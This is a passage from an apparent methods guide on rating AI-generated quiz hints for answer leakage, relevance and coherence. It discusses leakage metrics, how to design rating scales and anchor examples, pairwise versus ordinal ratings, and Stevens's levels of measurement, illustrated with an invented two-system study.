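A program can easily search thousands of hints for the answer word. For *TriviaHG*, a dataset of 160,230 hints, Mozafari, Jangra and Jatowt (2024) reduced every word to its dictionary form and deleted any hint that shared a word with the answer. Such a filter would miss their own example of a leak, in which the question asks who won the 2018 men's volleyball world championship and the hint is that the winners' official language is Polish. "Polish" and "Poland" have different dictionary forms, but anyone can infer one from the other.

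HintEval, the software package for scoring hints, has a lexical score based on shared words and a second score based on embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with related meanings get similar lists. The second score is the highest similarity between any word in the hint and any word in the answer. HintEval's *Answer Leakage* documentation works through four hints, the first two for a question about the capital of Austria and the last two for a question about the US president in 2009.

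| Hint | Lexical score | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| "This city, once home to Mozart and Beethoven." | 0 | 0.495 |
| "This city is called as Vienna." | 1 | 1.0 |
| "His lastname is Obama." | 1 | 0.967 |
| "He was named the 2009 Nobel Peace Prize laureate." | 0 | 0.332 |

Both scores pick out the two hints that contain the answer. The Nobel Prize hint fits exactly one person, but neither score detects this, and the hint's embedding score is the lowest of the four. The lexical score can also flag hints that don't leak the answer, because by default it counts common words such as "the". The answer "The Beatles" could therefore match almost any hint.

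Embedding scores can rank hints in the wrong order. Mozafari and colleagues show five hints for a question whose answer is Michael Jackson. "He is called the 'King of Pop'" scores 0.37 for leakage, while the statement that this musician has 39 Guinness World Records scores 0.53, the highest of the five. The Guinness hint is the least informative by HintEval's measure of how far a hint narrows down the possible answers. It probably scores high for leakage because "musician" is related in meaning to a musician's name.

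The embedding score also has no meaningful zero. Three judges rejected hints in WikiHint that contained the exact answer, but the accepted hints still average 0.49, so a score near 0.5 is normal for a hint that doesn't leak. Jangra and Muresan compared five automatic measures, including one for leakage, with the opinions of 41 people who used the hints. The measures only partly matched what people considered helpful.

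In the invented study, it is still worth running a word search before the ratings begin, to catch hints that contain the answer verbatim and that a tired rater might overlook. Rater A and Rater B have to judge the rest.

### Hard cases

Raters need a rule even for responses that contain the answer word. A word search would treat "It is either Mercury or Venus" like "The answer is Mercury", although the first only narrows the answer to two planets.

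A hint that gives another name for the answer leaks it as surely as one that states it. Examples are "In French its name is Mercure" for Mercury and "She was born Maria Skłodowska" for Marie Curie. The WikiHint judges excluded only hints that explicitly included the exact answer, and a rule worded that way would allow both. Translating a word or looking up a name takes no knowledge of the subject, so raters should treat synonyms, translations and close derivatives, such as "Polish" for Poland, as the answer itself.

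A hint that leaves only one candidate is harder to classify. "It is the planet closest to the Sun" fits only Mercury, so a strict rater might call it a leak. TriviaHG treats the same property as a strength. For its convergence score, an LLM lists up to 20 possible answers and checks which of them fit the hint. A hint that fits only the right answer gets full marks. One of the good hints in the HintEval paper, "He was the first Black president of South Africa", also fits only one person. If every such hint counted as a leak, a system could do well on this criterion only by writing vague hints.

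A better test is whether the learner still has to know something to get the answer. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a manual check of 100 of its hints for multiple-choice questions about images, to see whether any "revealed or entailed" the correct option. A hint entails the answer if the answer follows from the question and the hint by logic alone. For example, a hint that rules out three of four options entails the fourth. The hint about the planet closest to the Sun doesn't entail "Mercury", because the learner has to know the order of the planets.

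Whether a hint leaks the answer also depends on what the learner can look up. The people who rated the TriviaHG hints also typed each one into a search engine and spent five seconds on the results page. For 77% of the hints that Microsoft's Copilot had written, they found the answer on Google. A hint that requires knowledge in a classroom may require none from someone with a phone, so the instructions have to state whether raters should assume the learner can search. In the invented study, learners can't search.

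MRBench would count "The answer is Venus" as revealing even when Venus is the wrong answer. Under the definition used here, it isn't leakage because it doesn't reveal the correct answer, and Raters A and B will already mark it as irrelevant. But if it were recorded only as "no leakage", a program that states wrong answers would seem better at withholding answers than one that states correct ones. The raters therefore mark leakage as "none" and tick a separate box for a wrong answer.

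Hints that reveal little individually can also leak the answer together. If seven hints each rule out a different planet, a learner who reads them all only has to name the one that is left. This matters for systems that write several hints per question. Jangra and Muresan studied chains of hints designed to become more explicit, as a human tutor's do. For a chain, the rater should judge what the learner knows after each new hint. In the invented study, each system has one hint per question, but Raters A and B see both systems' hints, so they need instructions to judge each hint as if the learner had only that one.

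These decisions lead to the following categories, illustrated with hints to the Mercury question.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The hint gives no part of the answer's name, and the learner needs knowledge that is in neither the question nor the hint. | "It is the planet closest to the Sun." |
| Partial | The hint gives part of the answer's name, or names the answer as one of several possibilities, without settling which is right. | "It begins with M." |
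| Full | The hint gives the answer under any name or in any language, or the answer follows from the question and the hint alone. | "In French its name is Mercure." |

The definitions refer to what is in the hint and avoid words like "obvious" and "too easy", which two raters could understand differently.

### Two categories or three

The argument for a binary label is that the harm is close to binary, since learners can't unread an answer. A teacher deciding whether a system is safe to use needs to know how many times it gives the answer away, and yes-or-no labels provide that count directly. They also avoid a middle category, which raters can use for more than one purpose. In MRBench, for example, raters judging whether a tutor had identified a mistake were to choose "to some extent" when there was "ambiguity or uncertainty", so the label could mean either that the tutor had partly identified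 the mistake or that the rater was unsure.

The BEA 2025 results suggest that the middle category is also hard to reproduce. On the four teaching criteria, Kochmar and colleagues found four cases in which no team's program predicted the human label. In three of them, each on a different criterion, that label was "To some extent". These were failures by programs, and human raters may find the category easier.

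A binary label forces raters to count every partial leak as either "yes" or "no". If partial leaks count as "yes", a system that offers first letters gets the same label as one that prints answers. If they count as "no", a hint that gives the first letter gets the same label as one that gives nothing, and a developer may not notice that the system routinely does half the learner's work, as in the reply about the bacon strips. Graded labels preserve these differences, which tutors often need because they intend to give more away as a student struggles.

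Averaging graded labels can hide the serious cases. Suppose an analyst codes none, partial and full as 0, 1 and 2. A program with two full leaks in 30 hints then gets the same average as one with four partial leaks in 30, though most teachers would prefer the second. The coding also assumes that the step from none to partial is as large as the step from partial to full, which an ordinal scale doesn't establish.

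Rating leakage as "none", "partial" or "full", and reporting the number of full leaks first, avoids most of these losses. An analyst can merge "none" and "partial" later to get a binary result, but can't recover partial leaks from yes-or-no labels. This works only if the line between "partial" and "full" is sharp, so the instructions need to define it with the most care. A count of zero would still be weak evidence that a system never leaks, because 30 hints are too few to reveal a rare fault reliably.

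### Raters who already know the answer

Raters need to know the answer to recognise that "Mercure" or "Maria Skłodowska" gives it away, but knowing it also makes them poor judges of how obvious a hint is. Someone who has just read "Mercury" on the rating sheet immediately sees how "Its name is also that of a liquid metal" leads to the answer, and finds it hard to imagine how a learner would have to search for it. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, and it tends to make hints look easier than they are.

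Experts can also underestimate leakage. An expert who can name dozens of women in science may think that "She was a famous woman scientist" leaves many possible answers, but a learner who has heard of only one will write "Marie Curie" immediately.

A solver test avoids the problem by giving the hints to people who don't know the answers. For TriviaHG, six people who had not rated the hints tried 100 questions. They tried each question without help and, if they failed, read the hints one at a time until they found the answer or gave up. They answered 19 questions without hints and 67 with them. In a similar test for WikiHint, five people also answered more questions about people, places and other named things when they had hints.

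Success in such a test doesn't prove leakage, since hints are supposed to help. Success also depends on how well known the answers are. In TriviaHG, people solved 96% of the questions with well-known answers but 36% of those with obscure ones. To isolate leakage, a researcher has to withhold something that solvers should need. *Test-Time Hinting* withheld the image that each question was about and had programs, rather than people, pick the correct option from the text alone. A hint that helped them would have leaked, because they had no image to combine it with. With the hints, the programs never did significantly better than chance, which was 25%.

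The equivalent for the invented study is to recruit solvers who know very little about the questions' subjects. A full leak would give even them the answer, but a good hint helps mainly people who have some knowledge to combine it with. Each solver should first try the question without a hint, to exclude answers they already know. Nobody should see both hints to the same question, because the first would affect how they used the second. One group could receive System 1's hints for questions 1 to 15 and System 2's for questions 16 to 30, and another group the reverse. If these solvers regularly find the answer from a hint that Raters A and B marked "none", the raters have overlooked a leak or the definition needs another rule.

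### Why leakage and relevance need separate scores

A system can raise its relevance rating by leaking more of the answer, since the answer itself would get the highest rating. It can also avoid leakage by giving useless responses. MRBench contains examples of both, though it measured guidance rather than relevance.

| Tutor | Revealed the answer | Gave correct, relevant guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 9% | 67% |
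| Llama-3.1-405B | 19% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 76% |
| Novice human | 20% | 12% |

The novices revealed the answer much less often than GPT-4 did, though the raters judged them on only the 60 elementary conversations. But many of the novices' replies were short, vague and unhelpful, like "this is a good try".

An average would conceal such differences. The share of replies that didn't reveal the answer and the share that gave good guidance average 78.9% for both the expert tutors and Llama-3.1-405B, even though the model gave good guidance more often and revealed the answer twice as often. A teacher who cares mainly about students doing their own work would choose differently from one who cares mainly about correct explanations.

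The strength of the conflict varies in practice. Jangra and Muresan compared 18 models and found a trade-off between the information in a hint and leakage. For their user study, they chose a model from those that no other model could beat on one measure without doing worse on another, so they did not have to decide how much leakage to accept for more relevance. Niousha and colleagues suggest a similar trade-off in their programming course, where the tutor that revealed fewer answers also made the next step clear slightly less often (88.0% of messages against 89.2%). That difference was not statistically significant, while the fall in revealed answers was, so their results are at least as consistent with the view that a tutor can reveal fewer answers without making the next step much less clear.

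For the invented study, the researcher can report how many of each system's 30 hints are full leaks and then give the relevance ratings for the remaining hints. This prevents a system from gaining credit for relevance by printing the answer. The number of remaining hints has to appear beside the ratings, because a system that leaked on the hardest questions would be rated for relevance only on the easier ones.

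## Writing the categories of a scale

Two raters can agree about what is wrong with a hint, yet one may rate it "fair" and the other "poor". *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning*, a note on questionnaire design, explains that people interpret and use category labels in their own ways unless they share clear definitions. A study without reference texts has no answer key to reveal the problem afterwards, so the definitions have to be good before rating starts.

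The designer first chooses the number of categories and defines each one. The designer then writes a rule for borderline items, selects anchor examples (sample items shown to raters with the correct category and the reason for it) and decides whether raters may answer "cannot judge". Next, the designer does a small trial run to find where the definitions fail, revises and retests them, and freezes the wording so that raters apply the same rules to every item in the main study.

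### The source of the method

This way of building a scale comes from personnel psychology. In 1963, the psychologists Smith and Kendall published a procedure for making scales on which head nurses could rate other nurses. Groups of head nurses listed the qualities that mattered in the job and wrote short examples of behaviour that showed each quality to a high, acceptable or low degree. Other head nurses then assigned each example to a quality without being told which one it was meant to illustrate. Smith and Kendall called this step "retranslation", after the practice of checking a translation by translating it back. They dropped the examples that these nurses assigned inconsistently. Judges then rated how good or bad each remaining behaviour was, and the examples on which they agreed closely became marks on the final scale. Psychologists call the result a behaviourally anchored rating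 scale.

Retranslation works just as well for generated text. A designer can write a dozen hints, each meant for a particular category, and ask a colleague to sort them, unlabelled, using only the category definitions. If the colleague puts a hint meant for "medium" in "low", either the hint or the definition needs changing.

The method did not greatly improve personnel ratings. Landy and Farr reviewed the research in 1980 and concluded that a scale's format made little difference to the quality of ratings. But a supervisor rates months of someone's work from memory, while a rater of hints has the whole text in view and can compare it with the definition. Careful definitions may therefore help more here, though this is an inference rather than a research finding.

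### Choosing and labelling the categories

Survey research does not give a best number of categories. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews studies published from 1994 to 2022. In some, scales with more points were more consistent, but in others, very fine scales made ratings less reliable.

More categories also give raters more ways to differ, so percentage agreement can't be compared between scales with different numbers of categories. When Mei and colleagues tested their coders on five papers, agreement was 69% on questions with several options and 81% on yes-or-no questions. After correction for chance, agreement was almost identical (kappas of 0.52 and 0.51). The test was small and the two sets of questions covered different things, but it gives no reason to prefer two categories just for their higher percentage agreement.

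A more useful limit on the number of categories is how many differences the designer can describe and someone would act on. A one-sentence hint has room for few such differences, so three categories are enough: a teacher could use the hint as it is, it needs repair, or it should be thrown away.

Some designers choose an even number of categories so that there is no middle one. *EXPERT* (2025), which describes a program that scores image captions and explains its scores, used four points in its human evaluation to avoid neutral answers. This makes sense if the middle category means "no opinion". If it describes a real kind of item, such as a hint that gives away part of the answer, removing it forces raters to record something they don't believe.

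The numbers and words attached to the categories also affect the ratings. Jo and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which two groups answered on scales with the same verbal endpoints. People whose scale ran from −5 to +5 chose the lower half less often than those whose scale ran from 0 to 10, because they took a negative number to mean the opposite of the quality and not just its absence. In a 2007 study, numbering seven points from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 shifted answers towards the positive end. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* found that, in ratings of job performance, the usual verbal labels were more negative than people believed, which pushed ratings towards the top of the scale. If the lowest category for hints is called "terrible", raters will seldom use it, and a three-category scale will in effect have only two. Plain labels such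 as "low", "medium" and "high" avoid both problems, as long as the definitions make clear what each category means.

### What a good definition does

A good category definition names features that a rater can point to in the text. It excludes items that belong in neighbouring categories, and together the definitions cover every possible item. Each category differs from the next in only one way, because an item that was better in one respect but not in another would otherwise fit neither.

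Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, come close to this with a five-level relevance scale. They studied whether LLMs told to answer without reasoning still wrote reasoning before the answer, and five people rated 402 such passages for relevance to the question. A level 1 passage has no relevant content, and a level 2 passage is mostly boilerplate or only loosely related. A level 3 passage is on topic but offers no support for an answer, such as a definition or a restatement. A level 4 passage has at least one relevant piece of evidence, comparison, computation or inference, and a level 5 passage has several connected steps. A rater can find and underline most of these things in the text.

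Even so, some passages fit two levels. Suppose a model writes three sentences of filler and then "42 plus 79 is 121." The passage fits level 2 because it is mostly boilerplate, but it also fits level 4 because it contains a relevant computation. Another problem is that the lower levels describe how closely the text relates to the question, while the upper ones describe how much reasoning it contains, so an accurate and highly relevant definition can't score above 3. That suited a study of reasoning but would be a fault in a scale for rating the relevance of hints.

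Lei and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.919 for these ratings. Like kappa, alpha measures agreement beyond chance. They calculated it with ordinal distances, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. An alpha of 0.919 does not mean that raters chose the same level 91.9% of the time. The passages ranged from stock phrases to full derivations, which probably made agreement easier than it would be for 60 short hints.

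The ten-level scales for chatbot replies in *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) rely much more on adjectives. On the coherence scale, coherence is "good" at level 7, "better" at level 8 and "high" at level 9. A reply that follows clearly from the conversation could go in any of the three. The order of some neighbouring levels is also doubtful. On the relevance scale, a reply at level 4 has "most relevant elements", while one at level 5 covers only "some aspects" of the topic. On the consistency scale, a reply that fits the conversation but contains an obvious factual error matches both level 4 and level 5.

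Their three raters still agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (another coefficient corrected for chance) of 0.766, so good agreement doesn't prove that the definitions are good. Liu and colleagues had deliberately made many of the replies contradict known facts, and raters can recognise such replies without much help from a scale. The gap between 0.766 and 0.919 also doesn't show that Lei and colleagues wrote the better scale, since the coefficients, raters and texts all differed.

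Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, used a seven-point scale with labels at only three points. For quality, 1 meant "very poor", 4 meant "neutral or partially acceptable" and 7 meant "excellent". An output that was better than acceptable but short of excellent could get a 5 or a 6, with no rule for choosing between them. Most of the ratings seem to have fallen in this range, because the experts' average scores for the two kinds of system were 5.11 and 5.50. The two experts differed by an average of 0.67 points on the same output, more than the 0.39-point gap between the systems. Their intraclass correlation, which compares disagreement between raters with the differences between outputs, was −0.15, so the ratings did not reliably distinguish the outputs. Yao and colleagues list the scale as one possible cause of the low agreement,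 along with too little training, real ambiguity in the task and outputs of similar quality. With only 21 outputs, they could not separate these causes.

Overlapping bands make some scores ambiguous. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints a 2025 conference paper whose seven-point scale has one description for scores of 1 to 3, another for 3 to 5 and a third for 5 to 7. A score of 3 could refer to either of the first two descriptions, and a score of 5 to either of the last two, so readers can't tell which one the rater had in mind. Raters also have no rule for choosing between neighbouring scores within a band.

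A short scale with categories described in words can still have a logical gap. In Lai and Tetreault's scale, a highly coherent text had to be easy to understand, well organised and free of unnecessary details, but a text that failed any one of these conditions had low coherence. If raters applied these definitions literally, they would give a clear, well-organised email with one unnecessary detail a low rating, and almost no text would fit the middle category. The raters could still use the scale because they also saw an example of medium coherence with a short justification.

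Categories that count or name what is missing make it easier to vary only one thing between them. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), raters judged whether an answer was complete or was missing minor information, major information or everything. They also wrote an explanation and marked the sentences that were missing from the answer. Only the amount of missing information changes between categories, but the line between "minor" and "major" depends on the rater's judgement. For a later test, the researchers sampled more items from these two categories, where the written explanations were more nuanced than at the extremes.

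### Borderline items, examples and "cannot judge"

Some items will fall near a boundary however well the designer defines the categories. A simple rule is for raters to choose the lower category when in doubt and mark the item as doubtful. Having a rule matters more than its direction, because without one Rater A may put every doubtful hint in the higher category while Rater B puts them all in the lower. The rule lowers the ratings a little, but it applies equally to System 1 and System 2.

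Anchor examples show raters where the boundaries between categories are, so the most useful examples lie close to those boundaries. Two hints that differ only in the feature that decides the category are better than a brilliant hint beside a hopeless one. The examples should come from outside the main study, since a rater who has seen the correct category for one of the 60 hints can only copy it. Too many examples can overwhelm raters, so Lai and Tetreault gave their untrained online raters only a few per category.

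Raters may learn more from an example than the designer intends. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), online workers marked the words in a text that explained its label. Workers who saw examples with longer stretches of text marked chose significantly longer passages than workers who saw examples with only the most important words marked. Similarly, if every example of a highly relevant hint is long, raters may start to reward length. The examples for one scale should therefore be similar in length, subject and style.

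A "cannot judge" option keeps uncertainty out of the middle category. Yao and colleagues used a scale for perceived risk on which 4 meant "moderate or uncertain risk". An expert who was sure the risk was moderate and an expert who had no idea would have given the same number. Lei and colleagues avoided this problem in another part of their study, where raters classified texts by type and had a separate label for those they couldn't classify.

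A "cannot judge" option does little harm even if nobody needs it. *EXPERT* included one for explanations that raters couldn't assess meaningfully, and no rater chose it. However, raters may use it to avoid hard decisions. In the invented study, they are allowed to choose it only if they have looked up a hint and still can't tell whether it is true. "Cannot judge" doesn't fit in the order from low to high, so the researcher counts these answers separately for each system. If most of them concerned System 1, leaving them out without reporting them could make that system look better or worse than it is.

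### The scales for coherence and relevance

The leakage scale is already defined, but the invented study still needs scales for coherence and relevance. In the first draft of the relevance scale, a hint scores low if it does not apply to the answer or only repeats the question, medium if it partly applies, and high if it applies and adds something new.

Rater A and Rater B try this draft on a dozen hints for questions outside the 30, and write a few words to explain each rating. One pilot question is "Which planet has the shortest year?", and one of its hints is "It is the smallest planet, and it has two moons." The answer, Mercury, is the smallest planet but has no moons. Rater A chooses "medium" and writes "first half is right". Rater B chooses "low" and writes "false, no moons".

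The reasons show that both raters noticed the same fault, so the definition caused their disagreement. "Partly applies" could mean that part of the hint is true, as Rater A thought, or that the whole hint is true but vague, as Rater B thought. Without the written reasons, the researcher might have concluded that one rater didn't know the facts.

The researcher reserves the middle category for hints that mix true and false statements. If raters judged the hint by its true half, it would get the same rating as a hint that is entirely true, even though a learner who believes the false half will rule out Mercury. If they rated every hint with a false statement low, a developer could not tell a hint that needs one correction from a hint about the wrong planet.

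| Relevance | Definition | Anchor example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No statement in the hint is both true of the answer and new to someone who has read the question. | "It is the largest planet." | The only statement is false of Mercury. |
| Medium | At least one statement is true and new, but another is false of the answer. | "It is the smallest planet, and it has two moons." | The first statement is true and new, and the second is false. |
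| High | At least one statement is true and new, and none is false. | "It is the smallest planet, and it has no moons." | Both statements are true and new. |

Every hint now fits exactly one category. The rater first looks for a statement that is true and new, and rates the hint low if there isn't one. Otherwise, the rater looks for a false statement, and rates the hint medium if there is one and high if there isn't. A vague but true hint, such as "It is a rocky planet", is high, because relevance in this study doesn't include how much a hint helps. A hint phrased as an instruction, such as "Think of a liquid metal", counts as a statement that the answer is related to a liquid metal.

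The coherence scale follows the same pattern. Its three anchor examples begin with the same words, so raters can see that only the connection between the two halves has changed.

| Coherence | Definition | Anchor example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Two parts of the hint contradict each other, or the hint has no understandable meaning. | "It is the smallest planet, and only Mars is smaller." | If Mars is smaller, it can't be the smallest. |
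| Medium | Nothing contradicts, but the reader has to guess how one part connects with another. | "It is the smallest planet, and he carried messages for the gods." | The reader has to guess who "he" is. |
| High | Nothing contradicts, and the reader doesn't have to guess at any connection. | "It is the smallest planet, and it has no moons." | Both parts clearly describe the same planet. |

Raters ignore the question and whether the hint is grammatical or true. They count "it", "he" or "she" as clear when the pronoun stands for the answer, because nearly every hint would fail otherwise. They rate a hint with a single part high if its meaning is understandable.

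These definitions also determine how to rate the three hints about Marie Curie. The Warsaw hint is low on coherence and medium on relevance, since half of it is true of Curie and half is false. The Vienna hint and "She won a Nobel Prize" are high on coherence and low on relevance.

### Reading a pilot and freezing the wording

*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that poor agreement in a pilot can mean either that the task is poorly defined or that the texts don't differ reliably. If nearly every hint in the pilot is coherent, the few disagreements about coherence may be close to random, and a new definition won't remove them. Raters' reasons help to distinguish the two cases. Having raters copy out the words that decided the category, as Lei and colleagues did for their text-type labels, makes the reasons easier to compare.

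An overall agreement figure also doesn't show which criteria raters disagree on. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two researchers applied the same criteria to generated images, but only one had worked with the communities concerned. Their agreement was particularly low for pictures of guide canes, at 0.64. When the researchers calculated agreement for each criterion separately, they found an error that could be prevented by a small change of wording, to "at least one section". The method also applies to text, so a designer should look at coherence, relevance and leakage separately, and then at the individual hints on which raters differ.

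The revised definitions need a second pilot with new hints, because the raters remember the old hints and have discussed them. When the remaining disagreements no longer point to a fault in the wording, the researcher freezes the definitions. If the raters find another gap during the main study, they apply the frozen definitions and note the item. If a definition changed after 20 hints, the raters would have to rate those 20 again. Otherwise the first 20 and the last 40 would be rated on different scales, and any difference between the systems might come from the order of the hints.

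### Whether better wording improves the ratings

*RubricBench* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that criteria can change the verdict even when the evaluator stays the same. Its annotators chose the better of two responses, once using criteria written by people and once using criteria written by Google's Gemini model. With Gemini's criteria, the annotators' accuracy fell to 61.0%, where guessing would give 50%, and Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83.0% to 54.0%. But the two sets of criteria differed in what they covered as well as in how well they described it. The study also measured accuracy, not agreement, and raters who follow the same bad rule may agree perfectly on the wrong answer.

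A direct test of full definitions would give them to one group of raters and give another group only the labels, with the same hints and training for both. Lei et al., Liu et al. and Yao et al. each used only one version of their scales, so their results can't show what effect different wording would have had. The main argument for full definitions is therefore that vague scales don't settle how to rate some items.

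People can find faults in rating guidelines with some consistency. For *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024), two annotators checked each set of guidelines for eight types of fault, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed well on real guidelines, with an average kappa of 0.722. Asking a colleague to look for faults before the pilot is therefore sensible, though the study doesn't show how much fixing them improves ratings.

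Jo and colleagues had five LLM judges score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. When they changed one feature of a scale, such as the number of points, about 20% of the texts moved between the low, middle and high thirds of the range. Adding detailed criteria to the instructions hardly changed this. A researcher who compares an LLM judge with human raters should therefore give the judge exactly the same scale as the raters.

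### Continuous scales

On a continuous scale, raters mark a point on a line or give a number instead of choosing a category. In *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, Belz and Kow (2011) compared the two formats in six experiments on computer-generated language and concluded that continuous scales were workable and had distinct advantages.

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, reached a similar conclusion for chatbots. They took 50 conversations, each with replies by three programs and a human, and had 40 online workers rate the replies in each of four formats. In magnitude estimation, workers scored each reply relative to a human reply with a preset value. The table shows agreement as an intraclass correlation, where higher values mean more agreement.

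| Format | What workers did | Agreement on coherence | Correlation between coherence and readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | Chose a point from 1 to 6 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Magnitude estimation, fixed value | Gave a number relative to a human reply worth 100 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Magnitude estimation, varying value | Did the same, but a program had set the human reply's value | 0.81 | 0.77 |
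| Best-worst scaling | Ranked the replies from best to worst | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The format with the highest agreement also had the highest correlation between readability and coherence ratings. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers relied too much on the value given for the human reply. If workers used that value as a starting point for both ratings, they would have agreed more with one another, but their coherence ratings would also have been more like their readability ratings. This kind of agreement would be of little use in a study that needs separate ratings for coherence and relevance. The method also requires a human reply as a reference text. Without one, the designer would have to choose another standard and justify the value given to it.

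Research outside text generation doesn't show that continuous scales are better in general. Jo and colleagues' review cites comparisons from 2000 and 2011 in which neither continuous nor ordinal scales were consistently more reliable or valid, although the two formats tended to produce different ratings. The text-generation results from 2011 and 2019 are therefore a reason to consider a continuous scale, but not to expect better ratings from one. A continuous scale also gives raters no definitions for the points between its ends.

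### Rankings and pairwise choice

Raters who rank texts don't need to agree on what "medium" means. Belz and Kow (2010) ran three pairs of experiments on fluency and clarity. In one experiment of each pair, people rated texts on a scale, and in the other they said which of two texts was better and by how much. The preference judgements were more consistent, both between people and for the same person, and showed more significant differences between systems.

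Later work supports this for some criteria. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, compared a seven-point Likert scale with ranking on 100 news articles, each with four program-written summaries and one reference summary. For each criterion, 60 people took part, with three people per article judging all five of its summaries. On coherence, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.43 for ranking and 0.22 for the Likert scale. On repetition, agreement was higher for the Likert scale, at 0.27 compared with 0.18 for ranking.

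The reason seems to be that most summaries had no repetition. Raters could give all of these a 7 on the Likert scale, but the ranking didn't allow ties, so they had to put equally good summaries in an order that was probably arbitrary. The same problem is likely with the coherence of short hints. If both hints to a question are perfectly coherent, forcing Rater A and Rater B to pick the more coherent one would add noise.

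A pairwise choice needs two hints to the same question, which the invented study has. Each rater would make 30 choices per criterion instead of 60 ratings, and could mark equally good hints as ties. But a third system would raise the number of choices to 90, since each question would then have three pairs. More seriously, a preference doesn't show whether either hint is acceptable. If both hints print the answer, a rater may still prefer one, and a teacher who sees only the preference would not learn that both are useless. Ordinal categories record whether each hint is acceptable, but they can't record a small preference between two hints in the same category.

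Some studies use both single judgements and pairwise comparisons. For *Frankentext* (2025), which tested stories assembled from fragments of human writing, three people judged 30 stories one at a time and three people compared 20 pairs. The single judgements covered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a story was coherent. The comparisons covered qualities such as plot and creativity, for which a fixed standard is harder to write.

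### Yes-or-no checklists

A checklist replaces one judgement of degree with several questions of fact. *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations* (2023) used a single yes-or-no question to judge whether a program's written explanation matched the star rating the program had predicted. This allowed simpler rules and quicker training. For example, an explanation for a five-star rating had to mention only good points to count as coherent.

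Yes-or-no questions can raise agreement by removing distinctions that raters find difficult. When Lei and colleagues' raters sorted passages into five types, alpha was 0.873. It rose to 0.948 when the researchers merged the four types other than explicit reasoning into one. The raters and passages were the same, so the gain came entirely from no longer counting disagreements among those four types.

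The relevance scale in the invented study could itself be a checklist with two questions:

- Does the hint contain a statement that is true of the answer and new?
- Does it contain a statement that is false of the answer?

Answering "yes" and then "no" corresponds to high, "yes" to both questions corresponds to medium, and "no" to the first question corresponds to low, whatever the second answer is. The checklist also separates two kinds of hint that the scale rates as low. "She won a Nobel Prize" gets two "no" answers, while the Vienna hint gets "no" and then "yes". A developer would want to know whether a system mostly repeats questions or mostly makes false statements.

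A checklist can't express degree unless the designer adds a question for each step. A hint that gets the number of moons wrong would get the same answers as one that places Mercury outside the solar system, if both also contained something true and new. The designer also has to decide how to combine the answers, and counting the favourable ones would treat every question as equally important.

In the invented study, the researcher keeps the three ordinal categories because they show how many hints are poor and how the two systems compare. Raters also tick a box when a hint rated low contains a false statement. This takes almost no extra time and preserves a distinction that the relevance scale would otherwise lose.

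## What can be computed from ordinal ratings

Raters record categories, but most researchers compare systems by average scores. To compute an average, a researcher has to assign each category a number, and the choice of numbers can change which system scores higher.

In one possible outcome of the invented study, all 30 of System 1's hints are rated medium on relevance (partly relevant), while 15 of System 2's are rated low and 15 are rated high.

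| Scores for low, medium, high | System 1's average | System 2's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | System 2 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.5 | System 1 |

Every row uses the same ratings and the same category order, and only the sizes of the steps between categories change. The category definitions don't determine which sizes are right. A medium hint, for example, contains a true statement and a false one. A developer who can delete the false half might consider it nearly as good as a high hint, while a teacher who prints hints unedited might consider it hardly better than a low one.

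### Levels of measurement

The standard account of this problem is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. He wrote it in reply to a committee of British scientists that had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured. The paper divides scales into four levels according to what their numbers represent.

| Level | What the numbers record | Example | What a researcher can now use |
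|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are of the same kind | Types of error | Counts, the most common category |
| Ordinal | Also which of two things is greater | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | Temperature in Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Also whether two ratios are equal | Length | "Twice as long" |

A statistic is appropriate for a level of measurement if it leads to the same conclusion under every set of numbers that records the same information. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) illustrates this with temperatures. If the temperature rises twice as much from freezer to fridge as from fridge to living room, the three readings could be 0, 2 and 3, or 5, 15 and 20, but not 0, 1 and 3. Every permitted set gives the same answer about which of two groups of readings has the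 higher mean. Ordinal data permit any numbers in the right order, including all three rows of scores for the hints, and those rows lead to different conclusions about which mean is higher.

The median, or middle value, depends only on order, but it doesn't help here because System 2's middle falls between a hint rated low and one rated high. Calling that "medium" would again treat the steps from low to medium and from medium to high as equal, and Stevens warned against this kind of interpolation.

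Stevens granted averages of ordinal data a "pragmatic sanction" because they often led to useful results, but added that they are wrong to the extent that the steps between ratings are unequal. Others reject the use of his levels of measurement as rules for choosing statistics. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that such rules ignore old criticisms and newer methods of analysis. Williams also thinks researchers do better to examine the assumptions of each analysis than to follow a list of permitted ones. For averages of hint ratings, that means examining whether the steps are equal.

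### When an average is safe

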